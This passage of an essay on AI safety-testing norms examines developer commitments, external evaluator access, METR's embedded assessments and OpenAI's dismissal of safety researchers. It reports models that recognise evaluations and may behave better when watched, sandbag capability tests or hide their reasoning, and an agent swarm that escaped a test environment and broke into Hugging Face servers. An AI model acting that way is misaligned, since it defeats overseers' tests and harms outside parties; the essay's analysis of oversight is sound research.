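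Testing the opposite claim requires a record of what legislators did. Floridi accepts that evidence that successive declarations make binding agreements more likely would disprove the argument. Timing alone can't settle this, because companies tend to make promises when they expect regulation. A better test would compare how support for particular bills changed after an industry pledge with how it changed for similar bills on subjects where no industry had made a pledge.

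California's SB 53 turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty, but only after legislators had dropped the clause on outside evaluation. The companies' promises may have helped a law pass while also making stricter requirements harder to enact.

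## Measuring whether AI developers do what they promised

A company may keep or break a safety promise whether it made the promise sincerely or to avoid regulation. Researchers have tried to find out which companies keep their promises by scoring what companies publish, asking them how they test, and most recently working inside them.

### Scoring what companies publish

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had made commitments to the White House. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red teams, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

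The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect differences between the companies that existed before they signed.

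Three of the indicators concern red-teaming: whether a company does it internally, whether it uses outsiders, and whether the work covers every risk that the commitment lists. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for coverage. On the security of model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but 17% fits its company scores.)

A zero means the researchers found no adequate published evidence. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. Every company earned the point for reporting what its model can do, which it would want to tell customers anyway.

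The nonprofit SaferAI assessed companies' written promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%.

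They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of what most frameworks lacked was already in a competitor's. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

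Many of the promises were too vague to break. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that says it may consider a pause can keep its word just by discussing one. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so outsiders often couldn't tell what test result should trigger a response.

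The benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. Different weights would have produced different totals. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a framework contained a commitment rather than how good the commitment was.

Wang and colleagues counted public evidence, while Stelling and colleagues counted written promises, so Anthropic's scores of 80% in the first study and 34% in the second don't conflict. Neither study observed what companies did, so neither score is the share of its promises that Anthropic kept. A company could score well in both by writing good documents, whether or not its staff tested carefully. Companies that document more probably also do more, but neither study shows this.

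### What outside testers are allowed to do

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked more specific questions about testing. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including a survey that five of the companies answered. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), the overall scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI, 2.01 for Google DeepMind, 1.32 for Meta, 0.88 for Z.ai, 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud, 0.65 for xAI, 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for Mistral.

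For pre-deployment testing, the evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. Four of the nine companies documented external testing of their flagship models.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access | Safeguards removed for testers | Who may publish | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Testers, after company review | Not stated |
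| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Two to three weeks | Yes, including training to refuse | Testers, with company approval | After wide internal use |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Filters only | Company publishes a summary | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Not stated | Yes, including training to refuse | Not stated | Before wide internal use |

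These times are the longest any one tester had, so others may have had less. Two or three weeks is enough to run a prepared set of tasks but leaves little time to study an unexpected result, especially because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all capped how much testers could use their models.

OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind reported only that it had switched off the filters around its model. If that model had been trained to refuse, testers may have had to work around its refusals, and a low score would be weaker evidence that it lacked the ability being tested.

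Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had some control over what the public learned from external testing. OpenAI's testers could write freely about a model after its release if they tested the released version, but they needed approval to publish anything from before the release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had the final say over how their own system cards described external testing. These terms protect trade secrets, but they also let a company leave out an embarrassing finding without saying anything false.

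OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after many of its own teams had begun to use the model. Tests that late could still protect the public from a model that helps criminals, but they would come too late to guard against one that might sabotage research inside the company, a danger Apollo Research was looking for. Meta said its external tests came before its own teams used the model.

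Among the other five companies, Z.ai stated that it had commissioned no external testing before release. xAI named no testers in its system card, and the institute found no public mention of external testers at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Some of these companies may have had external tests that they did not disclose. xAI, for example, had signed its agreement with CAISI a month before the evidence cutoff, and CAISI does not have to publish its results.

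The institute also asked whether each company had released the version of its model that it last tested. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai had. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests, and that its model card did not mention them. Most small changes are probably harmless, but outsiders have to take the company's word that these were small.

When the institute asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice, only Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented". Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Yet OpenAI's framework got a higher grade than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI may have been further behind or may have judged itself more strictly, and a survey can't show which. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

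The institute found no company that had commissioned independent experts to verify its own dangerous-capability tests on its flagship model. An outside tester who runs a separate test can contradict the company's conclusion, but only someone who sees the internal records can establish whether the company ran its own tests as described.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, has gone furthest in this direction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The pilot covered only one month and examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes.

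METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports arguing that its models pose little risk. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assesses the company's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had access to some private material as well as the published report, and concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

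*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the danger that Anthropic's models would pursue harmful aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

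Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Studies of published documents cannot produce this sort of finding. But the review was "relatively lightweight", since the three reviewers worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

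That same month, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which it had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

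Other evaluators had less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needed permission. Anthropic planned an intermediate level of access that would let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions.

METR published its first results under closer access on 5 November, after spending about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Few outsiders had ever been in a position to disagree with a company about whether its own rule applied.

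However, readers could not check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the redactions probably didn't reverse the report's overall message. But the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

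METR is independent in some important ways. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But it accepts access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research, and a company that disliked its findings could choose a different evaluator next time. Anthropic was also about to go public when the November reports appeared, so it had a commercial reason to look open.

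OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreed scope makes the work manageable but may keep assessors from examining a problem that nobody thought to include.

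Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Around the same time David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. This is one person's judgement, but he had inside knowledge of the reports.

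### Models that suspect a test

Even an assessor who sees everything can only confirm that a company ran its tests properly. The company tests the model to learn how it will behave after release, which is harder when the model can tell it is being tested.

UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged that such awareness might be more common than the company believed, listing this among the limits of its argument.

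An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it suspects a test. Testers put it through 1,000 scenarios, and it suspects a test in 960 of them. It misbehaves in 10% of the other 40, so the testers see four failures and report a rate of 0.4%, which is 25 times too low. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 0.4% without bringing the estimate closer to 10%.

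Mythos 5.2 may not be like this. A model can notice that a scenario looks artificial and still behave as it otherwise would. It may also have similar suspicions during real work, in which case its good behaviour would carry over. But testers can't assume either, and they may undercount suspicion because they detect it mainly in the model's written reasoning. UK AISI found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

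Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately do badly. This is probably less common than ordinary mistakes by testers, but Google DeepMind checks its results for signs of it.

One remedy is to study real work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on tasks taken from records of its own staff using coding agents, with software simulating the rest of the computer system. It found the model slightly more misaligned than its predecessors, but found no evidence of severe misbehaviour. These tasks look more realistic than invented ones, although a model might still notice the simulation. METR could also study real work through its access to Anthropic's internal systems, but Anthropic withholds customer data, so METR can't see how the models behave with most of their users.

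These problems weaken external testing as well as a company's own. A developer could keep every promise in its framework, give outsiders plenty of time to test, and still release a model that behaves differently in use than it did in testing, which would be an example of means–ends decoupling.

### How much a system card should change an observer's mind

Because outsiders see so little, they have to infer a developer's conduct from its public actions. Some of these actions are much better evidence than others, as a hypothetical example with numbers shows.

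Suppose that out of 200 developers, half are real adopters, which test properly and act on the results, and half are nominal adopters, which only say they do. An observer who knows nothing else about a developer should give it a 0.5 probability of being a real adopter. Suppose also that 95% of the real adopters and 80% of the nominal ones publish a system card, because a card takes little effort to produce and everybody expects one. Of the 175 developers with cards, 95 are real adopters, so a card raises the probability only to 0.54.

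Suppose that 30% of real adopters delay or restrict a release, but only 3% of nominal adopters do, because they would lose sales for no benefit. Among 100 real and 100 nominal adopters, 33 would delay or restrict a release, and 30 of those would be real. Seeing a developer do so therefore raises the probability that it is a real adopter from 0.5 to 0.91.

| What the observer sees | Real adopters (of 100) | Nominal adopters (of 100) | Probability that the developer is real |
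|---|---|---|---|
| A system card | 95 | 80 | 0.54 |
| No system card | 5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| A delayed or restricted release | 30 | 3 | 0.91 |
| A normal release | 70 | 97 | 0.42 |

An act is strong evidence that a developer has really adopted a norm if nominal adopters rarely do the same, however admirable the act is. A missing card is also more informative than a published one, so critics have a reason to focus on companies that publish nothing. If a law made every developer publish a card, publishing one would no longer distinguish real adopters from nominal ones, though the card's contents still might.

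The percentages are guesses, and real companies don't divide neatly into two types. A company may test carefully for biological risks but carelessly for hacking. The example is useful mainly for showing that the result depends most on how often nominal adopters restrict their releases. If they restricted 15% of them instead of 3%, a restriction would raise the probability to 0.67 rather than 0.91.

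### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In the best-known restriction, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. The model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser and could write working attacks that exploited them, in some cases for less than $50.

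In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the decision with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had acted on a general fear of what people might do with fluent machine-written text, whereas Anthropic had found a specific danger that it could demonstrate. Some of the world's largest technology and security companies agreed to work with the model, and they would have had little reason to if the vulnerabilities were imaginary.

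Taken alone, the decision looks like the restricted release in the example and would raise the probability that Anthropic is a real adopter to 0.91. But the company could have had other reasons. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer a large new model to everyone, feared lawsuits if criminals used it, or hoped to win over governments and large corporate customers.

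Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the delay as one of several costly decisions the company had made for safety, though he granted that people could suggest ulterior motives for each. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly but thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of them. If such motives make nominal adopters fairly likely to restrict a powerful hacking model, the lower figure of 0.67 is closer to the truth.

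Judging a company by its most striking decision can also mislead, because normal releases count as evidence too. Anthropic had released many earlier models without a comparable restriction. If a developer restricts exactly one release in ten, and each release is an independent draw with the chances given above, the probability that it is a real adopter falls to 0.35. With two in ten, it is 0.88. The first figure is surely too low for Anthropic, because a real adopter would restrict only dangerous models, and most of the company's earlier ones were much weaker. Still, the calculation shows why an observer needs to know how many models deserved a restriction, which the tests are supposed to establish.

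Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is better evidence about its willingness to act than about its framework. The Future of Life Institute recorded that formal decisions under the framework did not apply when Anthropic assessed hacking risks for Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that it did release. Anthropic therefore probably restricted Mythos Preview by choice rather than because a written threshold required it, and it could choose differently months later.

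Other responses to test results require less sacrifice. Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It added protections, judged that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.5 as having high capability in biology and hacking, which calls for extra safeguards under its framework. In both cases, test results changed the release, but the companies decided for themselves that the safeguards were good enough, and a company that had adopted the norm in name only could do the same with fairly little effort. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is even weaker evidence, because the company acted at the government's request.

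### Four developers on the five levels

The evidence is good enough to roughly place some developers on the scale from the first section. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai cover most of the range.

| Level | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Published policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Tests before release | Yes, by its own account | Yes, with minor changes to the model afterwards | Partly | Says so, without details |
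| 4. Outsiders able to check | Increasingly, with redactions | Partly | Agreement with CAISI, but no published results | No |
| 5. Results that change a release | Yes, for Mythos Preview | None for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Filters for Grok 4, at an unknown date | No known case |

Anthropic is the only one of the four developers with good evidence at the top level. Its position on the fourth level depends largely on evidence from METR. METR's closest access began only in autumn 2026, so its evidence is of little help in judging how Anthropic tested earlier models.

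Google DeepMind's gap at the top is hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an early alert for hacking but stayed below the level the framework treats as critical, so the company had no obvious duty to hold the model back. A future model that crosses the critical level would be a much better test of the company's intentions.

xAI shows why a published policy shouldn't count for too much. It has a framework and system cards, but the institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, including no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. They also found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI could therefore carry out every test it reports and still have no rule that obliges it to act on them.

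Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, told the institute it had not yet published a framework. The company may do more than it publishes, since Chinese developers answer mainly to regulators. It also said a written policy requires it to notify a regulator if a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI said it had no such policy. But without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai's threshold is.

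## How testing becomes routine, and how to recognise it

The five levels classify developers by what they do while regulators, reporters and rivals are watching. Internalisation, the last stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's model, concerns whether a developer would keep testing without that scrutiny.

In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, a developer that follows the norm tests only if it expects its rival to test. Suppose its staff come to hate skipping tests, so that the developer loses 2 points to arguments, resignations and bad conscience whenever it skips. If the rival tests, skipping now yields 2 points and testing yields 3. If the rival skips, skipping yields −1 and testing yields 0. The developer therefore tests whatever its rival does, as it would with any penalty above 1 point. Unlike a fine, this penalty doesn't depend on an outsider catching the breach, because the developer's own staff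 tend to know. But if a close race raises the gain from skipping to 3 points, a 2-point penalty no longer prevents it.

### Training, repetition and permanent staff

Unlike doctors and lawyers, people who test AI models need no licence, so they learn much of the job by doing it and take their habits to the next employer. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 are an example. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they explain that Tomek Korbak came from Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Someone who has tested models from outside knows what access a tester needs and may consider it normal to provide it. But testers at AI companies who refuse an improper order can't appeal to an outside licensing body, as doctors can.

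As a company repeats a test, the burden of justification shifts from those who want to run it to those who want to skip it. The first time a company tests whether a model can help with weapons, somebody has to persuade managers to pay for it. By the tenth release, the test software is already written, the tests are on the schedule, and anyone who wants to leave them out has to explain why. Inertia can also keep a test in use long after it has stopped being useful for newer models.

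A permanent team with its own budget gives some employees a reason to defend testing when others lose interest. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, was unstable. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the team lost two leaders between July 2024 and April 2025, and that by then OpenAI had spread the team's work across several teams. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

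Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. That could mean testing has become part of everyone's job, or that it is no longer anyone's main job to assess the risks as a whole. An organisation chart can't show which is true. It would help more to know whether those leaders have their own budgets and can stop a launch.

The process ends when testing becomes a habit and people no longer decide whether to comply. Testing would then be like toothbrushing in Bicchieri's example, and would no longer be a social norm in her sense.

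### Why acceptance is hard to see

People make excuses and complaints while a norm is disputed, but hardly any once it is fully accepted. This evidence is therefore scarcest when the norm is strongest, and the silence looks the same as indifference. A breach would distinguish acceptance from indifference, since people who had accepted the norm would be shocked, but breaches of a well-accepted norm ought to be rare.

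Observers who take a norm for granted may also stop checking whether companies follow it. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author explain that they had assumed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would publish something like a system card with every leading model. Then Mahajan accidentally spent $6,000 running a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, instead of the cheaper version they had meant to use. The scores were surprisingly high, and when they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare, they couldn't find any. Until then, the fact that they hadn't objected could have been mistaken for evidence that OpenAI was complying.

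### Whether a norm ever settles

The political scientist Antje Wiener argues in *A Theory of Contestation* (2014) that people continue to dispute norms they have accepted, partly because they interpret the same rule in the light of different experience. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, uses this theory to redefine the third stage. A norm reaches it when it has all of the following:

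- formal validity, which means that official rules contain it;
- social recognition, which means that members of the group routinely expect it of each other; and
- cultural validation, which means that individuals find it appropriate in the light of their own background.

This definition drops the assumption that compliance becomes "almost automatic" and allows for continued argument about how a norm applies to particular cases. García Iommi tests it on the prohibition of torture, where the difference matters. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department defined torture so narrowly that many brutal interrogation methods fell outside the definition, but they did not argue that torture was acceptable. One can read this as proof either that the prohibition had never taken hold or that even officials who wanted to evade it could not openly reject it.

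In the 2025 disputes over whether a Google model was "experimental" and an OpenAI model "frontier", neither company said that testing was unnecessary. Such disputes are compatible with internalisation under García Iommi's definition. But if the definition doesn't include compliance, a norm could count as internalised among governments that torture or developers that skip tests, so a researcher would still need separate evidence of conduct.

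Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True (2012), in *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms*, question whether a norm is still the same by the end of its life cycle. They studied the United Nations' promotion of gender equality, including "gender mainstreaming", the practice of considering how every policy affects women and men. They argue that norms that spread widely tend to be vague, which lets people with different aims adopt them and keep changing their content.

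Pre-deployment testing fits this description well. In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs were concerned with spam and bias. A year later, Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with mass deaths, and by 2026 the US government mainly wanted to know about hacking. A single adoption curve from 2022 to 2026 would therefore combine several different practices. Some of this change is desirable, because a developer that still followed the 2022 tests perfectly would now miss the most dangerous abilities.

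García Iommi still calls the life-cycle model a "powerful heuristic device", and it remains useful as a rough guide despite the criticisms. Researchers can use it to ask who is promoting a norm and why others are adopting it, and should expect the answers to change. The model is much less useful for predicting when a norm will reach each stage. Researchers can address Krook and True's objection by following each version of a norm separately. Testing a model before public release to see whether it can help with biological weapons may be far along the cycle, while testing before employees use a model may be only beginning to spread.

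### Signs to look for

If developers have internalised testing, it should show when testing becomes inconvenient, since any developer can test when it is cheap and the public demands it. The mechanisms above suggest four signs of internalisation, although each could have another cause.

| Sign | Why internalisation would produce it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| New developers test without anyone asking | Founders and staff learned that testing is part of releasing a model | A law or a large customer requires it |
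| Tests cover every release and product variant | Nobody decides afresh whether to test | Automated tests cost almost nothing |
| Time for testing survives deadlines | Managers plan the launch around the tests | No competitor is close behind |
| Staff can object without penalty | Managers regard objections as part of the job | Skilled staff are too scarce to dismiss |

New developers have a poor record on testing. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were all founded in 2023, when specialists already knew the case for testing well. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 only after public criticism, and the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of external testers at DeepSeek or Mistral. Mahajan and his co-author judged the public evaluations of many other developers "wholly insufficient" for assessing risk. Some of these companies may test more than they publish, but later developers can't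 learn from tests that stay private.

California's SB 53 has made this sign harder to interpret. The most informative cases there will be companies that have a powerful model but too little revenue for the law's main duties to apply.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and product variants

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In their post, Mahajan and his co-author argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. It beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five benchmarks they compared, though by only 0.1 percentage points on one. They found no public sign that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 Pro for safety. They thought a catastrophe highly unlikely, mainly because OpenAI had filters against dangerous requests. But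 they worried about the precedent, and that researchers would underestimate what the best systems could do.

They soon corrected the post. Others had noticed missing cards for Pro versions since at least o3-pro in 2025, and a Pro version was probably the Thinking model with extra computation, which lets the system work through a problem several times and choose the best answer, rather than a separate model. According to a reader who commented on the post, OpenAI's reasoning was that safety checks on a model should establish that it is safe even if a malicious user builds such a system around it, so OpenAI has no need to repeat them when it builds one itself. The reader said that OpenAI had explained this position for o3-pro and only implied it for later versions.

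Whether this reasoning works depends on how OpenAI's testers scored the Thinking model. If a model solves a hard task in 10% of attempts, a system that makes ten independent attempts and always recognises a right answer would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One that chose among the ten at random would still succeed only 10% of the time. If the testers had already given the Thinking model many attempts and looked for the best, their results should show most of what a Pro version can do. If they had scored single attempts, the Pro version might cross a threshold that the Thinking model did not reach.

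When GPT-5 came close to OpenAI's threshold for high biological capability, the company also ran its biological tests on the Pro version, because extra computation can raise scores. Mahajan and his co-author replied that outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro warranted the same tests, or whether OpenAI had run them privately. They also pointed out that OpenAI sold and priced Pro as a separate model.

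OpenAI had a reason for not publishing the card that applied to a whole class of products, so the missing card is weaker evidence against internalisation than it first seemed. But customers use the complete system, and OpenAI could easily have added a few Pro scores to the Thinking card, or a short explanation of why none were needed.

### Time to test, and when to begin

According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4 had spent six months in testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. These tests involve training the model further on specialised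 data. Some testers had also worked on unfinished versions. In February 2025, METR had received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the unfinished versions were almost identical to the final ones. Automation can shorten a set of standard tests, so days in 2025 may have covered some work that took weeks in 2023. It helps less with an unexpected result, which somebody has to notice and investigate. The reported motive is more revealing than the number of days, because an internalised norm ought to withstand competitive pressure. According to The Decoder, sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

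OpenAI gave safety work more time after a serious accident. In July 2026 it disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The slowdown included a two-week halt to one kind of training for models OpenAI meant to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. In November OpenAI said it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

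These delays were costly and count in OpenAI's favour, but they followed an international embarrassment, so they don't show what the company would do in an ordinary month. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for twelve launches before resigning that autumn, wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Launch plans would be better evidence. Time for testing would have become routine if managers set the testing period first and moved the launch whenever the tests overran, even with no scandal in the news.

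The Hugging Face break-in also weakened the idea that release is the right deadline for testing. The agents did their damage before the public had access to them, so even perfect tests just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape their contained environment.

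Earlier in 2026, outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many OpenAI teams were using it, so requiring a review before internal use is a real change. But the post describes OpenAI's own reviews, and internal use has no launch date or public product that would let an outsider notice a missing review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A norm applies to people with a given identity, and an employee can have more than one identity. Korbak was both a safety researcher, whose peers expect frankness with outside evaluators, and an OpenAI employee with a duty to protect the company's secrets. These roles conflicted when OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and made Korbak the main technical contact.

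Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a disagreement inside OpenAI over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. On 1 September The Information published details of a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security staff examined the three researchers' phones. They found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to an outside researcher who was helping METR. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone, and the outside researcher denies being the source.

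Each of the three researchers said they were given a different reason for being fired. Korbak's response to the complaint about his communication with METR was that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Wang said she was told it was for opening an executive's email. In their letter, the researchers say that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

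OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's public statement, which mentions a breach of trust beyond what the letter described but doesn't say what it was. The company said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

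Wiener's categories help explain how both sides could sound sincere. OpenAI appealed to "clear policies", a claim about formal validity, whereas Korbak and colleagues appealed to the "working norms of the time", a claim about social recognition. They also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while the investigation was under way. Employees may well have broken a written rule while doing what their colleagues considered normal.

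The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI dismissed the three researchers because of their safety advocacy. All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development, but 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow it down, and the company did not dismiss them all. In November OpenAI also signed an agreement with METR, which the researchers had feared it would avoid. On the other hand, the three had unusually close contact with outsiders, and OpenAI gave them no written explanation that they could answer.

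For the remaining staff, the belief that they can object safely matters most. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is plausible, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. He proposes a more demanding early test, which is whether OpenAI writes clear and good rules for how staff may work with outside evaluators. Such rules would have to specify which channels employees can use, what they can share and who can approve an exception.

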